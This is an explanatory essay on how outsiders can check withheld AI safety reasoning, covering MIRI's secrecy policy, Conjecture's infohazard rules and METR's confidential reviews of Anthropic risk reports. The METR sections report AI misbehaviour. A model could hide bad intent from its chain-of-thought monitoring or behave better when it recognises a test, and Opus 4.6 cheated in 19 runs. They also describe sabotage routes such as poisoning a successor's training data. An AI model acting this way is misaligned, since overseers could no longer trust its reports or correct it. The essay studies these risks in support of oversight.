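# Checking AI safety reasoning that is not made public

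## What it means to check reasoning that is not published

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues aims its developers never intended. Much of the field's work consists of claims backed by arguments. For example, a company states that its new model could not help an amateur build a biological weapon, or a researcher warns that a training method is dangerous. In most of science, people publish their reasons along with their claims, so anyone with the skill and time can look for mistakes. In AI safety, people often keep some or all of their reasons private because they think publishing them would do harm, or because they have secrets to protect or laws to obey. Withheld reasoning is the evidence or argument they keep back, and it is difficult for anyone else to check.

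### Why the reasons stay private

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea can be dangerous without specifics, because a capable team that learns that a fission bomb is possible may work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to the most potent of many options that were already public. Redaction, the removal of particular passages before publication, works well against data hazards but poorly against idea and attention hazards, where the conclusion itself may be the harmful part. Secrecy also carries a risk if it is noticed, because an adversary who sees an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is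 worth having (Bostrom, 2011).

Companies also have more ordinary reasons not to publish their reasoning. The AI developer Anthropic publishes risk reports, which set out its arguments and evidence about how dangerous its models are. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, allows the company to redact these reports to meet legal duties (export controls, national security rules, contracts) or to protect trade secrets such as training methods, public safety, or personal privacy. Several of these reasons can apply to security details, since a full account of how a company guards its models would help anyone planning to steal one.

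A reader can't tell whether a redacted paragraph hides a recipe for a weapon or an argument that its author would rather not defend. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee, including a reviewer with no tie to the study, decide each restriction. Its members would sign a form stating who could misuse the material, how they could do so, how bad the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would suffice, and when to reconsider. If someone contested the decision, a second committee would take over, with at least half its members new. This process would let people challenge the decision to withhold an argument, but it would not check the argument itself.

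### What publication does

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case, with little help from the company, and published their review as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). DeepMind had reasoned that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The reviewers gave two counterexamples that involved no stealth. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike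 crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, and a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost it more than $460 million in 2012. Because the review is also public, readers can check these examples against the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss falls short of it, while CrowdStrike's damage, $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, exceeds it.

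In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen unnamed sources described the models as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. That many sources carry some weight, but nobody outside the companies can see the tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models were strong or the controls were weak, or whether the sources had seen different experiments or had all heard about the same one.

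Reasoning that is not published loses two benefits of publication. The first is error correction, in which people other than the authors find and fix mistakes. The second is outside credibility, which means that people who have not seen the material have good reason to believe the claim. The two usually occur together and are easily confused, but either can occur without the other. The history of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem includes an example of each occurring alone.

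Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles, a mathematician at Princeton, worked on it in secret for years before he confided in anyone. In NOVA's television documentary *The Proof* (1997), his colleague Nick Katz recalled that Wiles took him aside at tea in January 1993 and told him about the work. To let Katz check a central part of the argument, Wiles lectured on it in a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves", without telling the class what the calculations were for. The students stopped coming within weeks, leaving Katz as the only listener, and he found no error.

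Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge that June, and the next day it was on the front page of *The New York Times*. A mathematician who had not seen the manuscript had decent grounds for believing the proof, because Wiles was well regarded, he had presented it to experts in a series of lectures, and no one had objected. The proof had outside credibility even though it was flawed.

The journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* then divided the 200-page manuscript among six referees, according to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015). Katz, one of the six, went through his section with a French colleague, Luc Illusie. Katz did nothing else in July and August, and emailed Wiles a question about some line once or twice a day. At the end of the summer, Wiles faxed two answers to one of these questions, and neither satisfied Katz. The question had exposed a fundamental error, which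 Katz told NOVA "we had completely missed" in the spring. The error was in Wiles's extension of a method due to Matthias Flach and Victor Kolyvagin, which had been the subject of the lectures.

The same expert went through the same material twice and caught the flaw only the second time. In the summer he had a text, could stop at any line, and could put questions to an author who was obliged to reply, whereas in the spring he had been listening at the lecturer's pace. In May, someone could truthfully have said that a leading specialist had gone over the work in confidence and found nothing wrong, even though the flaw was already there.

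Until Wiles emailed colleagues about the problem, towards the end of November by his own account, only the referees and a few confidants knew of it. Other mathematicians had heard rumours and wanted the manuscript so they could try to fix the proof, but he withheld it. He found the repair on 19 September 1994, after months of work with his former student Richard Taylor. A referee's persistence had led to a sound proof, but for a short while after that date mathematicians in general had less reason to believe it than in June 1993. Nobody can say whether an open manuscript would have brought the repair sooner.

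People who withhold their reasoning have tried several substitutes for publication. The first is confidential review, in which chosen outsiders read the unpublished material and may report their verdict but not all of the contents. The second is delayed release, often after an embargo, an agreed period when only some people know the finding. The third is cryptography. An author can use a hash, a short string computed from a text, to commit to that text without showing it, or a zero-knowledge proof to convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

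### Three kinds of claim

How well any of these can work depends on the sort of claim being checked. Claims that a computer can check are at one extreme. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a machine verifies every step. No person could read that in a day, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that same evening that all 175,187 modules compiled and that two independently written checking programs accepted the whole proof. Sutherland, who works at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of Alpöge's employer, but the verdict rested on checking programs that anyone can run again rather than on Claude Code's opinion.

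*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, first certifies that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had to vet this themselves, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass every mechanical test. With AI risk, people have much more of this checking to do, because "the model is safe" has no agreed formal statement. Barrett and colleagues had to define severe harm themselves before they could begin, since DeepMind's safety case contained no definition.

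An outsider with permission and access to the model can test other claims, such as whether the model completes a dangerous task when asked, or whether the company's monitoring catches an act of sabotage that a tester has planted. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), studies suggest that tests limited to a model's outputs miss risks, and interpreting results reliably may require access to training data or the model's internal workings. Developers have security concerns about granting that deeper access, so some of the reasons for keeping an argument private also limit how well outsiders can test it. Access still depends on the developer's discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, and often amounts to sending queries and reading the replies.

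Other claims rest on judgement. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and added that ruling this out with confidence now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A single safety claim can mix testing and judgement. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weak support for the stronger statement that it lacked such stealth in actual use. A tester with access can settle the first statement. The second also requires a judgement about how closely the tests resemble actual use, and the reviewers declined to put numbers on the strength of the evidence because the numbers would have been too subjective. A second opinion on that judgement is worth having, but it is still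 an opinion, and how much weight it carries with outsiders depends on who gives it.

### What a reader's approval is worth

Some arithmetic helps here. The figures in the next few paragraphs are invented, except where a source is named.

Suppose an argument contains a flaw and each reader, working independently, has a 0.3 chance of finding it. The chance that all n readers miss it is 0.7ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 30% for one reader, 83% for five and 99.9% for twenty. The simplest argument for publication is that enough mediocre readers are more likely to find a flaw than one good reader. A chance of 0.3 is plausible. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment in which journal reviewers found on average three of the nine major errors that the experimenters had planted.

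The weak point is the assumption that readers find flaws independently. Suppose that nobody in the group can see half of all flaws, and that each reader has a 60% chance of finding any other flaw. A single reader still succeeds 30% of the time, but five readers together reach only 49%, and no number of readers can exceed 50%. Shared training or shared documents can create such a blind spot. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that peer reviewers seldom see the data or code behind a paper, and adding more reviewers without the data will not uncover an error in it. This problem is especially likely with withheld reasoning, because its holder usually picks a few readers from a small field and gives them all the same file. The total number of readers can also overstate how many checked a given section. Wiles had six referees, but the editor had split the manuscript among them, so only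 two read the faulty section.

An outsider who hears only a reviewer's verdict needs to know how often that reviewer rejects unsound arguments, but outsiders rarely know this. Suppose that 100 of 200 arguments are sound, and that a reviewer passes 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. Of the 135 arguments approved, 95 are sound, so approval raises the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to about 70%. If the reviewer passed only 10% of the unsound arguments, 95 of 105 approved arguments would be sound, and the probability would be about 90%. Passing more of the sound arguments makes much less difference. A reviewer who passed all of them, and still passed 40% of the unsound ones, would raise the probability only from 70% to 71%.

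All this assumes that the verdict is published whether or not it favors the author. A published rejection from the lenient reviewer would cut the probability to about 8%. But if the author can suppress a rejection, outsiders can't tell a rejected argument from one that was never reviewed. If half of all authors seek a review, outsiders would assign a probability of about 40% to any argument without a published verdict, including those that were rejected.

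An author who is allowed to withhold reviewers' verdicts can also keep asking reviewers until one approves, and publish only that approval. The table gives the probability that an argument is sound when outsiders see one approval and the author could have asked several reviewers, whose mistakes are independent.

| Reviewers the author could try | Each passes 40% of unsound arguments | Each passes 10% of unsound arguments |
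|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 56% | 79% |
| 10 | 50% | 61% |

If an author can choose from ten lenient reviewers, readers learn almost nothing from an approval. An easy fix is for the author to name every reviewer before the review starts and give each of them the right to publish their verdict.

### Questions to put to each case

The five questions below apply both to journal referees and to evaluators, which are outside organisations that test AI models or examine developers' safety claims.

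Katz's two readings show how much depends on who saw what. Anthropic has a usable test for redacted documents. It counts a risk report as significantly redacted if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

It matters who chose the readers, because an author can pick friends or people who share the author's blind spots without meaning any harm.

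How much a review tells outsiders depends partly on what the reviewers may publish. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, and it is typically unclear whether the assessors may discuss their work. An auditor who has read the full text and may say publicly whether the redactions are reasonable tells outsiders much more.

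An outsider needs to know what changed as a result of a review. If no claim, test or decision changed, the argument may have been excellent or the review may have been weak, and the outsider needs some way to tell which.

The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed Anthropic's risk reports as a gain in transparency but added that they still rely largely on self-reporting. This limits what an outsider can verify without trusting anyone involved.

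## MIRI's decision to keep its research private from 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long based in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest organisations in AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, initially to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky came to think that a more intelligent AI would not necessarily be more moral, and around 2003 the group turned to alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the aims people intend. It worked largely on mathematical questions and usually published its results. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private, without naming anyone outside the organisation who would check them.

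### What MIRI announced

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, wrote in a post that the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result inside MIRI unless they explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. Soares described the work only in outline. MIRI had begun new lines of research in 2017, and in the most ambitious it was looking for a replacement for gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks through many small corrections. MIRI expected systems trained this way to be too opaque to align. Its staff were writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their ideas about alternatives.

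MIRI kept its research private partly because alignment research might help people build powerful AI sooner. Soares explained the worry with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers any faster, and if MIRI's insights were like that, Soares thought MIRI should share them as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. A similar insight might speed up AI in general. Soares thought it very difficult to predict what a given insight would lead to, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

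He also thought that MIRI's researchers were censoring themselves. They knew that an idea about alignment might turn out to be dangerous years later, so they shied away from ideas they had not yet vetted. When MIRI held retreats at which everyone understood that the discussions would stay private, participants reported that they could think more freely. Those reports are the only evidence he gave, and people can feel freer without doing better work. His last reason, a minor one by his own account, was focus, since researchers who don't have to explain and defend unfinished ideas can spend that time developing them.

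Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money, help outside researchers and get feedback from them. He expected MIRI to offset some of the harm to recruitment but to bear most of the other harms in full, including the loss of feedback. He added that he was explaining his thinking on the decision, not offering an argument that should convince any rational reader, so outsiders could not fully check the case for secrecy either.

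Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness in potentially dangerous research. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the policy was useful, if only because it would produce data about the consequences.

The policy had exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019 after an internship at OpenAI, agreed with MIRI that his research would stay public by default, because he wanted to collaborate with the wider field. In 2020 he published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, and his colleagues Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy each published a substantial new theoretical framework. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI listed this work but warned that its public research was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. The published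 work was therefore a poor basis for judging the quality of the private work.

### How donors tried to judge the work

From 2016, a forum user called Larks wrote a yearly review for donors that compared each AI safety organisation's papers with its budget. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), a post on the widely read blog Slate Star Codex, referred donors to the review and told those in a hurry to search the page for its conclusions.

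This method stopped working for MIRI. In December 2018 Larks noted that MIRI had published almost nothing that year, and admitted to finding this very awkward. Insisting on seeing research pushes researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money, but funders who don't insist can end up paying charlatans. MIRI's silence could have meant that it had made important and dangerous discoveries, but also that it had failed to produce anything worth publishing, that its team enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets, or that there was misconduct. MIRI's staff were generous with their time when Larks asked questions, but talking to them could not settle which explanation was true. Larks's view had not changed much a year later, and Larks wrote in the 2019 review that the lack of disclosure made it hard to donate to MIRI in good faith.

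A MIRI-funded researcher who published most of her own work replied that it was fair to judge an organisation by its public output alone, but that keeping some work private should not disqualify it. She compared private research to management overhead. A charity with high overhead may still do more good per dollar than one with none, so donors should look only at its output. Under this rule, donors count private work as worth nothing, which protects them from charlatans but is most unfair to an organisation whose private work is its best. The rule also made MIRI look more expensive each year, because its spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, while an unknown share of its results stayed private.

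Other donors had relied on private conversations, but the best-documented example predates the policy. In late 2016 one donor explained a gift to MIRI by citing several conversations with its researchers over about three years, along with a fraction of its published work. The donor could not always follow the researchers' reasoning. But at least once, the researchers managed to explain an idea more than a year after first failing to, which suggested that some of their intuitions were sound before they could put them into words. This is evidence about the researchers and their earlier work, but it doesn't show whether the programme that began in 2017 was working.

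The same caution applies to a 2016 review in which technical advisers assessed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, a large funder. Open Philanthropy concluded that the output was about what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The donor thought this was unfair because it gave too little credit for framing new problems rather than solving them. Because the papers were public, the donor and Open Philanthropy could at least base their disagreement on the same documents.

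After 2018 there was nothing comparable. Larks suggested that large donors might read the private research and endorse it, so that small donors could rely on their judgment, but knew of no such arrangement. None of the funders or forum members in these exchanges reported having read the research. One person who knew MIRI told Larks that they were not personally worried about abuse of secrecy and expected the staff to be working much as before. This person vouched for the staff's character, perhaps reliably, but gave no opinion on the quality of the research.

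MIRI continued to attract funding while keeping its research private. By December 2020 it had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others, enough that it held no formal winter fundraiser. Open Philanthropy supplied more than two-thirds of the total. MIRI thanked its funders without saying what any of them had seen of the private research, though a small donor might have taken the funding as a sign that someone well informed had examined it.

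### The private research fails

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new research but said it was disappointed with the concrete results so far. Larks gave this little weight, arguing that organisations' accounts of their own progress mostly reflect how optimistic or salesy they are. That is a sensible general rule. The disappointment turned out to be an early sign of failure, but an outsider with nothing to compare the report against could not tell whether MIRI was in trouble or just being modest.

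A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He and Yudkowsky had also lost hope because they thought the work was moving too slowly to be finished before someone built human-level AI. Some colleagues still believed in the theory and tried to rescue it, and others left.

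Outsiders had fairly good reason to believe this announcement, because a research group that depends on donations gains little by declaring its main project a failure. A claim of success from the same people, with the same amount of visible evidence, would have been much less credible. The admission was of limited use to other researchers because it gave no technical account of what MIRI had tried. They learned that the approach had disappointed MIRI, but not which parts of it to avoid. In 2018, Soares had named duplicated effort as a drawback of releasing results late.

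The correction came from inside MIRI. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved into small groups that lived and worked together in rural areas. MIRI said that they got feedback faster there, ran more experiments on the questions they disagreed about, and changed direction more often. It said the biggest of these changes was leaving the 2017 research.

In 2023 MIRI began to prioritize policy work and public communication over research. Its leaders had lost most of their remaining hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and politicians and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. Its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which it had to argue for publicly.

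### Whether outside readers could have seen it sooner

Soares's answer in 2018 was that the work was too unformed for outsiders to get much from it. He compared it to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who explored electromagnetism by intuition and filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later turned those pages into a few equations, and most scientists were better off waiting for the equations. Soares added that people who had read MIRI's published papers often badly misunderstood their purpose.

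There is some independent support for this. One person who attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory promised to write up an idea from it, found it fairly easy to explain at a party, and got completely lost when trying to put it on paper. A member of MIRI's board had argued in 2016 that research begins as a vague idea in one person's mind, then becomes a partly verbal intuition that a few officemates can share, and only much later becomes something a whole field can read and agree on. Many ideas turn out to be illusory along the way, and the ones that survive may take years to develop. A reviewer who sees an idea when only a few officemates share it will struggle to tell which kind it is. The donor from 2016 replied that trying to explain an idea clearly is still useful, because it often shows the author that they understand it less well than they thought.

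The Faraday comparison is weaker than it looks. People remember his notebooks because the ideas in them were right, but the notebooks of a failed programme might have looked much the same at the time. Maxwell was also an outside reader of unformed work, and he could not have written his equations if Faraday had kept that work private. In any case, the comparison is an argument against publishing to everyone, and it is compatible with showing the work to three or four readers who agree to keep it secret. Soares allowed for something close to this when he said MIRI might share particular findings with other closed safety groups, or with a trustworthy project that cared about the same questions.

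The problems such readers could have found depend on which of Soares's three explanations was correct. A mathematician might have spotted a flaw in the theory, and an experienced engineer might have noticed poor execution by running the software. If the subject was too hard or the work too slow, readers could only have compared their own judgement with MIRI's. Published work had already shown that outsiders could find some kinds of mistake. In 2019 Larks reviewed two critiques of MIRI's decision theory by academic philosophers. Larks thought the philosophers' objections to the theory failed, but that they had convincingly shown that MIRI's authors misunderstood the academic literature they were attacking.

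A reviewer could also have checked MIRI's progress without understanding the theory. Soares wrote in 2018 that many at MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress. The reviewer could have asked them to write those feats down, with dates, and counted a year later how many they had achieved. Such a review would probably have confirmed in late 2019 that concrete results were falling short, and donors would have had more reason to take the shortfall seriously. It might not have ended the project any sooner, because the people who knew the work best were still hopeful.

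### Conjecture's written policy

MIRI's announcement gave a default and a set of reasons, but few rules. Conjecture, a London start-up that worked on alignment, tried to write the rules down in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which applied to information that could speed up the development of human-level AI. The policy classed projects as secret, private or public. Staff could discuss a secret project only with people on a written list of names, a private project with members of listed groups, such as Conjecture itself or another safety organisation, and a public project with anyone. Any new technical or conceptual project that might conceivably advance AI capabilities was to start as secret. The policy also covered Conjecture's interest in a published technique for training networks faster, because revealing that interest could draw attention to the technique.

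Conjecture justified the short lists with some arithmetic. If 30 people each have an independent 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. Adding reviewers also lowers the chance, but only slightly if there are few of them. Three reviewers who are each 99% reliable would lower the 74% to about 72%.

Connor Leahy, the chief executive, held most of the power. As "infohazard coordinator" he had access to every secret and private project, and he set each project's secrecy level together with its leader. He could veto adding names to a secret project's list. He also decided whether a leak had been intentional, and an intentional leak meant dismissal. If he came under suspicion, a co-founder would take over the case. One reader objected that the policy mainly described process and gave five examples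 but no test for deciding what was hazardous.

Conjecture's policy allowed a private project to become public only if all its members agreed and a strong majority of external "trusted sources" approved. Conjecture suggested Yudkowsky, Hubinger and two other alignment researchers for this role, but it was still approaching people when it published the policy. They would have judged whether the material was safe to release, not whether it was correct. The policy also told staff to share secret and private information by word of mouth and keep it out of writing where possible. This makes leaks less likely, but it leaves a later reviewer with little to read.

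Four months later, Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that the policy bound all employees, that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one, and that Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. It also conceded that most of the company's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Conjecture decided to publish faster and with less polish to get more criticism, but exempted anything hazardous.

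Conjecture moved to a new research programme that aimed to build AI systems which reason in human-like steps, and withheld details of the plan under its 2022 policy. In 2023 a group of anonymous critics wrote that they could not properly evaluate the programme without them. They also worried that staff were poorly placed to challenge the company's strategy, because only Leahy could see all of its work. Conjecture called their article a hit piece and said that it contained inaccuracies and attacked strategies the company had already dropped. The critics recommended that, if the details were dangerous, Conjecture should show them to a few trusted researchers outside the company. The policy already allowed this, since the list of people who knew a secret could include outsiders.

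## METR's confidential reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some critics wanted Conjecture to show its plans to a few trusted outsiders, which would have been a form of confidential review. In 2025 Anthropic tried this with a complete safety argument, which it showed to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do. By November 2026 METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. In two cases it published both its original review and an update that reflected Anthropic's revisions, so readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

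### The pilot report of 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that the company's scaling policy might later impose. It covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It focused on Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when drafting began.

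Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It argued that, in general, Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across interactions. Anthropic then examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and argued that each added little risk.

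On 20 August 2025 Anthropic sent METR a draft showing the planned redactions and their replacement text. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company also supplied a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that the model had not crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about an early version of the model.

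METR then sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions that its assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. For example, METR wanted to assume that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that Anthropic had not withheld essential information. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the answers, and sought interviews with staff who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentation. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee. That person's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but one interview is a weak test of a company's honesty.

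METR asked for more detail in five areas, and one of these requests exposed a mistake. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of bad intent, but a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of this kind of training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible. Its staff had misunderstood one another about how the training worked. Anthropic revised parts of the report and now states there that training probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It adds that it moved away from the practice in newer models.

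The public could not have caught this mistake, because the wrong answer was in a private questionnaire. METR did not have the training records either, but it asked a precise question that Anthropic had to check those records to answer. Katz's questions similarly led Wiles to re-examine his own proof.

Anthropic said it redacted some text because it could help people misuse AI, and other text because it was commercially sensitive. It asked METR to comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, which assured readers that Anthropic had not removed anything else without marking it.

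Two of the redacted details mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The other was how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR recommended summarising this material, and readers can see from the published report that METR received it. METR could not verify the compute estimate, so both METR and readers rely on Anthropic for its accuracy.

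METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was with Anthropic's argument that a deceptive model would need to plan its deception in visible text. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might be simple enough to need no written reasoning, especially after training that penalised such reasoning, though it thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4. Because a model might not write down its reasoning, METR also doubted that Anthropic could rule out evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. Its third concern was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. These were the three significant issues that remained, out of six in an earlier draft. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR's review but did not endorse every concern.

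### Two readings of the Opus 4.6 report

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and that its tests had found no sign of such goals. It also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests, and that the model's limited abilities would make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's safeguards. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied the five passages it planned to redact and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

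Anthropic labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR reported that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that Anthropic should have cited operational security as well as public safety for the fifth. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic's interests somewhat while adding little to the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

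Anthropic and METR exchanged a good deal of information in private messages, outside the report. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they would not know about a fact that Anthropic mentioned only in a message unless METR told them.

METR dealt with this by trying to note, at each relevant point in the review, when an opinion rested on redacted text or a private exchange. It also left some withdrawn criticisms in the review under the heading "Issue resolved by private correspondence". For instance, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and METR had objected that the change was unexplained. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the change privately, so readers know that the explanation satisfied METR but not what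 it was.

Other labels were more informative. METR disclosed that Anthropic's automated scan of its training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that a basic human check had found nothing more worrying among those tasks than among the rest. METR also disclosed methodological problems in an Anthropic experiment that measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic thought the model's true performance was probably lower than it had reported. As a result, METR was slightly less worried about that ability but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

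METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but had two major objections. First, Anthropic's tests for misaligned goals might not be sensitive enough, because the model could tell that many of the scenarios were artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that made it doubt the tests had caught everything. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Second, Anthropic had little evidence setting an upper limit on what the model could do, and relied mainly on a small survey of its staff. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was public and became available only after the release.

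METR sent Anthropic its draft on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. The table shows how many objections remained open before and after the revisions in this case and two others.

| Report | Significant issues, before and after | Minor issues, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | 6 → 3 | 17 → 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 → 6 | 15 → 9 |
| Automated research, February 2026 | 5 → 4 | 4 → 3 |

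The pilot's figures understate how much the list of objections changed, since METR added some objections while removing others. In the two 2026 cases, the only changes were removals.

Most of the objections that METR did not repeat in its Opus 4.6 review were ones Anthropic could answer by writing a better argument. METR had complained that Anthropic's argument covered only one stage of training as a source of dangerous goals and never specified which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Neither complaint appeared in March, and METR changed its verdict on the claim about training from "mostly agree" to "agree".

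METR's objections that called for new experiments generally remained after Anthropic revised its report. In March METR still wanted measurements of how well the model could reason without writing its reasoning down, and an investigation of how evaluation awareness affected the tests. It remained "uncertain" whether the model would be unable to hide bad goals. These objections remained partly because Anthropic returned its revised report six days after METR sent the draft review, which left little time for new experiments. But Anthropic could have resolved at least one remaining objection by adding a few sentences. METR wanted it to state that its conclusion depended on other major AI developers not using Claude on a large scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. The pilot report had contained such a condition, but the revised report still did not.

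METR published both reviews and told readers to start with the first, because that one assessed the report as METR originally received it. Publishing only the second would have made the original argument look better than it was.

### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic soon began publishing broader risk reports that covered several threats, and expected to issue one every three to six months. In May 2026 METR published a review of the section of the February report on the danger that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic considered the risk of a catastrophe from such automation very low. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company, and that AI research would be an early indicator for other fields.

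Anthropic judged what Opus 4.6 could do mainly from a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, with modest improvements to the software around the model. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

The risk report's section on automated R&D had no marked redactions but relied heavily on unpublished evidence. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied the survey's questions, a description of its follow-up with participants, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR also used the answers to its earlier questions about Opus 4.6.

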